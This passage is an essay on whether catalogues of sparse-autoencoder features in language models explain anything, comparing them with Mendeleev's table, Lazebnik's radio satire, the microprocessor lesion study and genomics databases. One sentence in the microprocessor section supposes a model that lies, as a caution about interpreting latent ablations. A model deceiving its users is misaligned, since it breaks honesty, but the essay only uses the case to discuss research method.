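Chemists value the periodic table because an element's position in it indicates some of the element's properties. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted the properties of elements that chemists later found. *Zoom In* describes a small example of such an order. Each curve detector responds to curves at a particular angle, and as an image rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts. A researcher who found detectors for every angle except one would have reason to look for the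 missing detector. Most entries in a catalogue for a language model have no known position of this kind, so researchers can't see where the catalogue has gaps.

*Zoom In* also sets a much higher standard of evidence than today's catalogues meet. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. They created images that excite the detectors most, examined photographs that strongly excite them, drew artificial curves, and rotated the images. They traced how earlier neurons produce the detectors and how later neurons use them. They also wrote the weights for a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. An automated label usually rests on only one of these methods, examining strongly activating examples. The essay therefore supports spending many hours on a few entries more than it supports labelling millions.

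### A biology and a physics of deep learning

Theorists have recently proposed a specific place for interpretability within a larger science. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the rules of training and predict measurable quantities, such as how fast a model's error falls as the model grows. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

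Simon and colleagues recall the saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and they hope a theory of training could make sense of neural networks in the same way. Interpretability researchers would describe a mechanism, and theorists would explain why training produced it. Theorists could also work out when the assumptions behind feature dictionaries hold. In return, interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain. The paper lists three that theorists have already taken up.

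Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and the model reads "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

Fourier features appear in networks that learn arithmetic on a circle, such as adding hours on a clock. The network represents each number a as an angle θ_a and can add two numbers by means of a rule from trigonometry:

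cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is 270 degrees and five hours are 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract the 12.

The remaining phenomenon is feature geometry, the shapes that related features form in activation space. Theorists try to derive these shapes from correlations in the training data.

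These cases show that theorists do use findings from interpretability, but they give only limited support to large catalogues. Researchers discovered induction heads and the Fourier method by taking small networks apart, and only some of the work on geometry used SAEs. Learning mechanics also differs in emphasis from a catalogue. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse statistics, and they remark that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. Such a theory may not need the labels of individual latents, such as latent 26326, but it might need data on how often latents fire, how the angles between their directions are distributed, and how both change during training.

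If training is like evolution, dictionaries from successive stages of training would be like fossils, showing how a model's features changed. Most catalogues describe only finished models, but Gemma Scope 2 covers each model before and after chat tuning, so theorists can compare two points in the model's training.

### What theorists would need from a catalogue

To prepare for a general theory, a catalogue must let researchers compare models. They can't compare the directions directly, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. They can instead run two models on the same text and compare where their latents fire. If two latents each fire on 100 words and share 80 of them, they fire on 120 words in total and overlap on two thirds of these. But a high overlap doesn't prove that the latents stand for the same thing. Olah and colleagues warn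 that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies may fire together on most images. A photograph of a fur coat would separate them, but only if the test images included one. Simon and colleagues report that the apparent similarity of whole models depends heavily on the measure, and they list the choice of measure as an open problem.

People must also be able to correct the catalogue. Dayhoff found many transcription errors in published sequences and resolved them with the scientists responsible. Museums keep a type specimen for each species, so that the name still refers to the same species if the description changes. A latent's number and direction serve the same purpose, and anyone can replace a bad label without changing them. Faults in the dictionary itself are harder to repair. If one latent mixes two features, a curator cannot simply split it, because training fitted all the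 latents together. Training a new dictionary produces new entries, and findings about the old ones may not apply to them.

Biologists also learned to check the inferences they drew from their databases. When they find a new gene, they can search for a similar sequence whose function is known and infer that the new gene shares it. According to Strasser, journals at first published such inferences based on the match alone, but soon required an experiment. Interpretability journals and conferences could likewise require an experiment to support a feature's label.

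Finally, theorists have to use the material. The *Atlas* met this condition, and within about twelve years it was among the fifty most cited scientific works of all time. Downloads and searches of feature dictionaries are weaker evidence of such use, since a person may look up a latent out of curiosity. Better evidence would be a theory that someone could not have developed or tested without a large catalogue.

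### How one could tell that the preparation had failed

Defenders of almost any collection can call it preparation for a theory if they set no deadline for producing one. When critics compare the collection to a heap of stones that nobody has made into a house, the defenders can always answer that the theory is still to come. *Zoom In* offers the microscope as an encouraging precedent. Microscopes contributed little to science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one. But people could use the same story to defend any instrument that has produced nothing so far, and they rarely tell stories about the instruments that never produced anything.

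Waiting for a theory to explain the catalogue is also harder to justify for networks than for nature. Ox insulin is the same molecule today as in Sanger's time, so its sequence stays useful even if explaining it takes decades. Developers replace language models within a year or two, and a catalogue loses most of its value once people lose interest in its model, unless universality holds and other models share the same features. Cataloguing a network also lacks the urgency of collecting a vanishing species. As long as an open model's weights survive, anyone with enough computing power can train a dictionary for it later, once there is a question to answer. The best reply is that many researchers lack that computing power and can explore only the dictionaries that Google DeepMind or Alibaba has already built.

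The case for the catalogues would be weaker if theorists kept gathering their own data from small networks even where a suitable dictionary exists, or if researchers could not match the entries for one generation of models with those for the next and had to start a new catalogue with every release. A subtler danger is what the philosopher Ulrich Krohs, in the issue that Leonelli edited, calls convenience experimentation. Automated tools make certain low-risk experiments so easy that scientists drift towards the questions those experiments can answer. In interpretability, this would mean a growing number of papers about what latents respond to, without progress on how networks compute.

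Defenders could make their view testable by saying in advance what the catalogues should make possible. They might predict, for example, that common concepts acquire latents earlier in training than rare ones, and check this in dictionaries for several models. They might also set a deadline for turning the catalogues into a classification. Dayhoff took nine years to get from the first *Atlas* to an arrangement by superfamilies. The first dictionaries with millions of latents appeared in 2024, so at her pace a comparable classification would be due by about 2033, and probably sooner, because computers can now do much of the comparing.

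## The case that cataloguing takes the place of explanation

Some critics worry that a growing catalogue lets researchers feel they are explaining a network when they are only describing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), who work in the field, make this criticism in *Evaluating Explanations*, a broader study of what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They took up that question because two research groups had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for how the same model solves the same task, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

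### Beetles and stones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband drew in an 1894 address between nomothetic sciences, such as physics, which look for general laws, and idiographic sciences, which describe particulars. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fear that idiographic work tends to drift from explanation into description. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that a pile of facts is no more a science than a heap of stones is a house. They also wonder whether counting and sorting all of a model's features is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

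Windelband did not regard idiographic work as inferior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband*, he associated it with history, which he argued is a science of the unique and unrepeatable. A historian can explain why a particular war broke out without a law about wars. A trained model is also the unique product of its data and a random starting point, and an inspector who has to approve one model needs to know about that model rather than networks in general. But a historian connects events to one another, while most catalogues of latents are closer to an alphabetical list of a war's battles, which would explain nothing.

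Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a field can mature without laws. They claim only that fields with laws to test have tended to progress faster, and they do not compare any fields in detail to support this. They also do not object to starting with a catalogue. They quote the writer Adam Shimi's remark that every science starts with someone cataloguing rocks, and add that somebody has to build a theory at some point. They and the people who see the catalogues as preparation therefore disagree mostly about when to stop collecting.

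### How dictionaries score as explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation in this field has to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. SAEs do well on the last condition. If a team claims that a latent responds to French text, anyone can test the claim by running new passages through the model. SAEs do only moderately well on tracing causes, because a dictionary describes one part of a network and needs other work to become a full causal account.

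Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare valid explanations by a longer list of virtues, which they take from four traditions in the philosophy of science. SAEs score well on accuracy but get the lowest mark for general laws and for unification, the power to connect separate observations. For an explanation E and observations x₁ to xₙ, unification is the average, over the data that might occur, of

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

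Suppose two latents are each active on half of all passages. A catalogue that gives only these rates provides no reason to expect the latents to fire together, so the probability that both are active is ½ × ½ = ¼. The fraction is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. Under a theory in which one latent drives the other, so that they always fire together, the probability is ½. The fraction is then 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, which is one bit of unification.

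Two people gave these marks, using a rubric to judge what each method encourages its users to value. Circuit research gets the same low marks for unification and laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. SAEs also get some credit for using a single dictionary for every activation in a layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give more weight to whether an explanation is hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is easy to vary, because a believer could replace the goddess or the reason for her grief without changing any prediction. It also wrongly predicts that winter comes everywhere at once. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons without details that could be replaced in this way, and it correctly predicts that Australia has winter during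 the northern summer.

Dictionaries contain many latents that help to reconstruct an activation but barely affect what the model does next, so a team could change them without contradicting any observation of the model's behaviour. A team can also enlarge the dictionary whenever it fails. If a tester finds that a model has information about a chemical for which no latent exists, the team can train a dictionary twice the size. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 reports a related complaint from the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey that dictionary size has no natural stopping point. As the dictionary grows, a latent for dogs gives way to latents for breeds, and later perhaps to one for wet golden retrievers.

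Enlarging a dictionary to repair an awkward result is an ad hoc evasion only if that result is the sole reason for doing it. If the team had predicted beforehand how common a concept must be to get its own latent at each dictionary size, training a larger dictionary would test that prediction.

### Charging for the length of a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a limit on this freedom. They imagine a sender who transmits a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, a fixed cost that matters little when there are many activations to send. For each token, the sender then only has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With L₀ active latents out of D, and B bits for each value, the message needs at most about

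L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) then says that among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, researchers should choose the one with the shortest message.

For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues take a public dictionary of 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on an average token, and allow 7 bits for each active latent's value. Identifying each active latent takes another 14.6 bits, so the message is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation itself, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one latent would ever be active, which is as sparse as a dictionary can be, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, apparently because they multiplied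 two terms that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary's message is still shorter, but by much less than the published total implies, and the comparison favours it because it omits 7 per cent of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods omit nothing.

Under this formula, a dictionary 64 times as large, with 1.6 million latents, needs only 6 more bits per active latent. It would therefore produce a shorter message if it reached the same accuracy with 50 active latents instead of 65. Larger dictionaries are acceptable under MDL if their makers can show that they shorten the message.

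The method also changes whether a compound such as "French legal text" should have its own latent. Suppose a tenth of all passages are French, a tenth are legal, and the two are independent, so 1 per cent are both. With separate latents for French and legal text, the sender needs 0.938 bits per passage to say which are active. If a third latent replaces the other two on passages that are both, the average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours the compound. But the message grows to 0.954 bits, so the compound is worse under MDL.

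If instead 9 per cent of all passages are both French and legal, the compound version needs only 0.598 bits and meets the MDL criterion. The network may still represent language and law separately, so the shortest description of its activations is not always a list of its features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to ensure that a dictionary identifies the features the network uses.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method only on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the small ones learned dots and fragments, and the very large ones learned something close to whole digits from the data. The SAE with the shortest message learned pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but digits have an obvious set of natural parts, and the text a language model reads may not.

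### Causes, connections and incentives

MDL can make a catalogue more compact, but critics of catalogues have other complaints, which they often fail to separate. One is that a label describes when a latent fires but not why the network has it. A latent labelled "French text" may exist because identifying the language helps the model predict the next word. It may also be a by-product of some other distinction that happens to coincide with language in the data, or of the SAE's own training. The label, passages and score could be the same in each case. A description of when a latent fires doesn't imply why it exists, so adding more labels of the same kind can't supply the reason.

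A list of parts also omits how the parts interact. Suppose two chat models each have latents for French, questions and polite replies. One model is polite only when the user both writes in French and asks a question, and the other when the user does either. Their lists of parts are identical. This is also a logical gap, but researchers can fill it by adding the connections between latents to the list.

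SAEs make the connections easy to neglect. Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people be able to understand each latent separately, so that the explanation of several active latents is the sum of their individual explanations. This requirement is sensible because nobody can keep millions of possible interactions in mind. They allow small hierarchies, in which a latent for birds can be active only when a latent for animals is. But a dictionary built this way is poorly suited to finding cases where one latent reverses the effect of another.

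The complaint that easily counted output draws effort away from harder questions is about researchers' incentives, so it could be true even if every catalogue entry were correct. Only evidence about how researchers spend their time can settle it. The biologists Sydney Brenner and Robert Weinberg made similar criticisms of large-scale biology. According to elsiejang1's summary of Sharkey's analysis, interpretability inherited its standards from neuroscience, where finding a unit that represents something interesting already counts as progress. Neuroscientists celebrated a neuron that fires at pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers celebrated a "Donald Trump neuron" in an image classifier. Researchers can resist these incentives, however, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in 2025.

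### The broken radio

Biologists have their own versions of the argument about parts and connections. One is *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) by Lazebnik, a cell biologist who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, and an older colleague had warned him that every such field reaches a stage at which people understand less the more facts they learn. To find out why, Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music.

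They first raise money to buy many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and publish papers on whether changing a part's colour affects the sound. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at radios and study the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which is named the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs.

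Eventually the biologists have catalogued every part, described every connection, and recorded what happens when they remove any part or combination of parts. Sometimes this is enough to fix the radio. If a component that is red in working radios is black and smells burnt in the broken one, they can replace it. But the radio may also be silent because several adjustable components have the wrong settings, which doesn't change how they look or how they are connected. Lazebnik thinks the biologists would then fix it only by luck, although any trained repairman could do it.

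He attributes the difference to language. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the key quantities for each component, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, so an engineer can calculate what the radio should do. The biologists' diagrams put their favourite component in the middle of the page, with arrows to everything else.

The story is a satire, and Lazebnik admits that he may exaggerate. The story fits the labels in a catalogue better than the dictionary underneath. Nobody can calculate from the label "mentions of support resources" how a model's output will change if the latent's value rises from 2 to 3. The dictionary contains exact numbers, which the biologists studying the radio never recorded. But researchers have no equivalent of the circuit diagram that would let them work out the model's behaviour from those numbers without running the model.

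### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's idea into an experiment. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, a close variant of which ran Atari's games console. Electrical engineers understand it completely. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors, which made an exact simulation possible.

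Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and alter anything. They applied standard neuroscience methods and compared the results with what engineers already know about the chip.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of these 385 carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that only Donkey Kong happened to need in this test, though a neuroscientist might call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

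The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions found some real connections, but for one game it missed how the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the registers.

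One of the methods, non-negative matrix factorisation, resembles an SAE. It rewrites the activity of all the transistors as weighted sums of a few components. Jonas and Kording extracted six components, some of which closely matched the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording thought the components gave little insight into how it processes information. None of the methods recovered the hierarchy of instructions, registers and logic gates that engineering students learn.

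The experiment is good evidence that complete data and unlimited access do not by themselves produce understanding. It is weaker evidence about SAEs, which it did not test and which can extract thousands of components instead of six. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that they used the methods naively and studied only a narrow range of behaviour. Still, the lesion results should caution anyone who switches off a latent and finds that a model stops lying. The latent might represent something that lying requires, such as keeping track of what another person knows, and have no special connection with dishonesty.

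### Compression and finer interventions

Defenders of the catalogues can reply that a description can also explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression. Someone who knows the equation of a pendulum and its starting conditions doesn't need a table of its positions. By this standard, a dictionary that cuts a message from 5,376 bits to 1,405 has captured some regularity in the network, even if part of the saving comes from lost detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression alone is not enough, because a zip file doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the original.

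Compression comes closer to explanation when it uses a relation between entries. Suppose that half of all passages are about animals, and half of those are about birds. With separate latents for birds and for other animals, a sender needs an average of 1.62 bits per passage to report which are active. If the sender first reports whether the passage is about an animal, and only then, if it is, whether that animal is a bird, the average falls to 1.5 bits. The the shorter message uses the fact that all birds are animals, which the separate entries leave out, so a catalogue shortened this way would be less like a list.

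Networks also permit finer experiments than Lazebnik's biologists performed. The biologists mostly removed components and cut connections, and when they studied the length of the radio's antenna, they concluded only that longer was better. An interpretability researcher can set a latent to any value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that experiments on networks are exact and perfectly reproducible, although they admit that understanding remains elusive. Jonas and Kording had almost the same access to their chip, so access alone can't fully answer Lazebnik's criticism.

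Another advantage is that researchers can choose simple tasks. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game. With a language model, a team can write a thousand prompts that differ only in one name or number, raise a latent's activation in small steps, and fit a curve to the change in output. If the curve also predicted the results on new prompts, the team would have the kind of quantitative relation that Lazebnik found missing in biology, though only for one latent and one task.

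Lazebnik's radio example also suggests a test for whole catalogues. Someone could secretly alter a few weights in a small model so that it makes a particular mistake, then ask two teams to repair it, giving only one of them the catalogue. If the team with the catalogue repaired the fault faster and with less damage to the model's other abilities, that would be good evidence that the catalogue is more than a collection of unconnected facts.

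## What the history of genomics shows

Since the 1990s, biologists working in genomics, the study of an organism's entire DNA, have listed the parts first and tried to explain them later. Their experience gives some evidence about which hopes for feature dictionaries are reasonable and which faults to expect.

### A periodic table of genes

In 1996 the geneticist Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, described in *Science* what a finished human genome would offer. MIT News summarized part of his article under the heading "Periodic table". According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Genetics in the 21st Century*, a summary of one of his lectures, much of twentieth-century chemistry built on Mendeleev's periodic table, and biologists would soon have their own complete list, of 100,000 human genes. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *January / February 2000 Bulletin*,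 Lander called the coming table of biology's building blocks "wholly akin" to the periodic table.

Biologists got their list, but it was much shorter than Lander's round number. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, counted 20,687 protein-coding genes and expected to find some more. Theorists had come closer. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), several researchers had used population genetics to estimate about 30,000 genes, with an upper limit of 40,000. One such argument assumes that each gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring a harmful mutation per generation. With 100,000 genes, every egg or sperm cell would then have one new harmful mutation on average, which may be more than natural selection can remove. With 30,000 genes, the average would be 0.3.

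The list also lacks the periodic table's informative order, since a gene's position on a human chromosome rarely indicates what the gene does.

### Hypotheses first or data first

In 2010, ten years after the first draft of the human genome, *Nature* printed two short essays on whether the money had been well spent. In *Point: Hypotheses first*, Weinberg (2010) complained that small laboratories testing specific hypotheses found it so hard to raise funds that young people were avoiding them, and he feared that many fields of biology would lose their brightest recruits. Todd Golub replied in "Data first". According to *hypotheses or data first*, the biologist Cottenie's notes on the exchange, Weinberg saw little progress from a decade of abundant genome data, while Golub saw breakthroughs that researchers could not have made by starting from hypotheses.

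Weinberg could be right about money even if Golub was right about the breakthroughs, since a large project can succeed and still leave other research short of funds. Weinberg and the champions of genomics both wanted to find mechanisms, but they disagreed about how. *Journey to the Center of Biology*, a history of genetics that Lander and Weinberg wrote together, calls the discovery of the mechanism of heredity the field's greatest achievement of the past millennium. *Defining the Scientific method*, a 2009 Nature Methods editorial on the debate that followed Anderson's essay, had asked whether parts lists and correlations count as science when nobody has a model of how the parts work. It answered "a qualified no" on the usual definition of the scientific method.

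Sydney Brenner, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the roundworm *C. elegans*, made a more technical objection in *Sequences and consequences* (2010). He argued that systems biologists, who try to deduce how an organism works from measurements of its behaviour, face an inverse problem that is impossible to solve. Similarly, if you are told only that two hidden numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and hearing the sum again doesn't help. But "impossible" is too strong where researchers can intervene. If you can set one of the numbers to zero, the new sum gives you the other, and subtracting that from 10 gives you the original value of the first.

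*Sydney Brenner (1927–2019)*, an obituary from the biochemists' society ASBMB, quotes some of his remarks about large-scale biology, such as "High throughput: No input, no output." It also mentions that he was responsible for a complete map of the worm's nervous system. *Sydney Brenner—a personal perspective* adds that he pioneered a method of sequencing DNA in bulk. He evidently did not object to complete catalogues when he knew what he wanted from them.

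### How a gene gets its label

Most genes in public databases get their labels without an experiment. A machine reads the DNA as a string made up of four different letters, and a program looks for stretches that could be genes. This is fairly easy in bacteria, because cells read a gene three letters at a time and stop at any of three of the 64 possible triplets. In random DNA, a stop would appear about once every 21 triplets. The probability of 300 triplets in a row without a stop is (61/64)³⁰⁰, less than one in a million, so a stretch that long is probably a real gene.

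The program next translates the gene into the protein it encodes, searches a database for a similar protein with a known function, and assigns that function to the new gene. This often works, since similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and related proteins often have the same function. The new gene is then added to the database, where a later search may find it and assign its listed function to another gene.

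Biologists use the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared vocabulary, to label what genes do. According to the *Guide to GO evidence codes*, every annotation carries a code for the kind of evidence behind it. The codes cover experiments, evolutionary relationships, computational analysis, author statements, curator judgements, and automatic annotation. IDA, "Inferred from Direct Assay", means that somebody tested the gene's product in a laboratory. IEA, "Inferred from Electronic Annotation", is the only code that no curator assigns, according to the guide. Nobody reviews IEA annotations one by one, although Gene Ontology's *GO Annotations* notes that people generally check a sample by hand.

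A label assigned by a program can still contain a good deal of human judgement. UniProt's *Electronic Gene Ontology annotations created by transferring manual GO annotations* (2015) describes how curators study the reviewed proteins in UniProt's Swiss-Prot database and write rules such as "a protein with these sequence features in this group of organisms has this function". A program then applies each rule to every unreviewed protein that fits. UniProt updates these annotations regularly, so a curator who corrects a rule can correct thousands of labels at once.

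### How errors spread

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often such labels are wrong. They chose 37 families of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, whose members biochemists had already studied in detail. The families belong to six superfamilies, each containing enzymes that speed up different reactions. They collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to these families, and counted a sequence as mislabelled if it failed any of four checks: it had to fit the pattern of the superfamily, fit the pattern of the family, contain the amino acids that the reaction needs, and score above the family's cutoff for membership.

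Swiss-Prot, whose entries curators review by hand, had an average error rate of about zero in four of the six superfamilies. The rates were much higher in GenBank NR and TrEMBL, which rely mainly on automatic labels, and in KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. In the enolase superfamily, 22 to 24 per cent of the labels in each of these three databases were wrong. The rate was over 60 per cent in another superfamily and 3 to 8 per cent in the best one. In NR, 90 per cent of the labels for mandelate racemase, an enzyme in the enolase superfamily, were wrong.

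The audit seems reliable, because its method had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins that biochemists later tested. But Schnoes and colleagues had picked difficult families, in which closely related proteins may catalyse different reactions, and they warn against applying the rates they found to proteins in general.

In 85 per cent of the mislabelled NR entries, the label was too specific. It named a particular family when the evidence showed only which superfamily the protein belonged to. Some labels also lost qualifying words. For example, "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" is the name of a part that many related proteins contain, but some databases gave it as the function of whole proteins. Readers would think that one enzyme carried out both reactions, which no enzyme in that superfamily does.

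Schnoes and colleagues also found signs that wrong labels had been copied. One NR sequence was labelled "mandelate racemase" but clearly resembled a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and eleven nearly identical sequences had the same wrong label. Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 were mislabelled, but by 2005 the share was about 40 per cent. Copying could cause such a rise even if nobody became more careless. Suppose 95 per cent of the original labels are correct, and a correct label stays correct nine times out of ten when it is copied. After five rounds, 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or about 56 per cent, are still correct.

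Corrections don't spread in the same way. NR is partly an archive, where usually only the scientists who submitted a sequence can change its label. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the mislabelled entries, the databases had corrected three.

Their audit covered only well-studied enzymes. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) describes a laboratory test of 122 proteins from a little-studied class. Some lacked the activity they were labelled with, and the tests confirmed four other activities among them. Sequence comparisons in the study suggest that at least 78 per cent of the class may be mislabelled. This estimate covers only one class, but it suggests that errors can be most common in classes that few people have studied.

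### A cell with a nearly complete parts list

Even correct labels would leave some genes unexplained. The best evidence comes from a bacterium that a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built to have as few genes as possible. The team started with a bacterium that had a synthetic genome of 901 genes, and used existing annotations to design a smaller genome that should have been enough. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, that design did not produce a living cell. The researchers then disrupted genes at random to learn which ones the bacterium could live without.

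The result, published in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0, with 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA. It doubles about every three hours, compared with one hour for its natural ancestor. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that nobody could give a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes, or 31.5 per cent. Biologists had a general idea of what 84 of these did, such as the type of reaction involved, but didn't know what the other 65 did. Some of the 149 genes also occur in humans.

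Deleting genes one at a time can also mislead. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) explains that the designers had to watch for genes that the cell could lose individually but not together. If two genes do the same essential job, the cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both. Switching off one latent at a time could mislead researchers in the same way.

Biologists have since explained many of the unknown genes, partly by reasoning about what a cell needs. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) propose looking for functions as an engineer would. A cell has to dispose of toxic by-products and damaged proteins, for example, so some of its genes probably do this. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, studied the 56 proteins that still had no informative label. About 61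 per cent of these have no part that resembles a known protein family, compared with 11 per cent of all the cell's proteins, which explains why copying labels had not worked.

Mushegian and colleagues compared the proteins' predicted three-dimensional shapes with known ones, because related proteins may keep similar shapes after their sequences have diverged. One protein looks like a transporter. The cell has genes for processing certain sugars but no known way to import them, so this protein may import them. Another essential protein resembles a bacterial toxin, but all four amino acids that the toxin needs have changed. A program that copied the best match's label would have labelled it a toxin.

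Mushegian and colleagues estimate that about 15 per cent of protein genes are unexplained, and they predict functions for about a quarter of these. Even if experiments confirm every prediction, roughly one protein in nine will still be unexplained a decade after biologists completed the list. This considerable progress required a theory of what cells need as well as better databases.

### What "functional" meant in ENCODE

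ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, is a project to map the working parts of the human genome. In 2012 its members published 1,640 sets of measurements on 147 cell types. In their summary, they assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 per cent of the genome, and journalists reported that most supposed junk DNA was useful.

The 80 per cent depends on a broad definition. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as a functional element if it encoded a product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding. One such event in one type of cell was enough. By the consortium's own figures, the share falls sharply under stricter definitions.

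| What counts as an element | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the events that ENCODE measured | 80.4% |
| Copying into RNA | 62% |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that package DNA | 56.1% |
| Any event except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Accessible DNA or a region where a regulatory protein binds | 19.4% |
| A precise binding site or a protein's "footprint" | 8.5% |

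In biology, "function" often means an effect that explains why something exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but organisms have hearts because of the pumping. ENCODE's measurements can't separate the two kinds of effect. Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, objected that natural selection preserves less than 10 per cent of the genome. If 80 per cent were functional in this sense, at least 70 per cent of the genome would have to keep its function while mutations changed it freely. *On causal roles and selected effects* (2017) adds that about half of the genome consists of elements that spread by copying themselves, and that these elements have functions that serve themselves rather than us.

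Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argued that biologists measure conservation against sequences they only assume to be useless, and that regulatory DNA can change more freely than protein-coding DNA. The consortium had also found signs of recent selection on variants inside mapped elements in DNA unique to primates, so some elements probably matter even though other mammals lack them. This is a good reason to think that conservation across mammals underestimates how much of the genome is functional, but it falls far short of supporting 80 per cent. The consortium itself allowed that some of its elements are probably neutral.

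The dispute did not discredit the measurements. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) notes that critics objected to an extremely loose definition of "function". The consortium was more careful with another label, "predicted enhancer", for regions that seem to raise the activity of genes. It reported that more than half of those tested acted as enhancers, and suggested a more cautious name for the group.

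### What the catalogues made possible

Genomics has also had successes that are hard to imagine without large catalogues, such as comparative genomics. Brenner promoted the pufferfish as a model because its genome is unusually compact. Pufferfish and humans last shared an ancestor more than 400 million years ago, so a stretch of DNA that is still similar in both has probably been useful to both lineages. Biologists can find important DNA this way before they know what it does. ENCODE's critics relied on an estimate, also from comparing genomes, that selection preserves 3 to 8 per cent of the human genome.

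Searchable databases have been just as useful. More than 240 of the minimal cell's 438 proteins closely resemble well-studied ones, so biologists could reconstruct much of its metabolism and simulate it on a computer. Schnoes and colleagues used the same kind of resource to find the mislabelled enzymes. A catalogue with many errors can help people correct it, as long as part of it is based on experiments.

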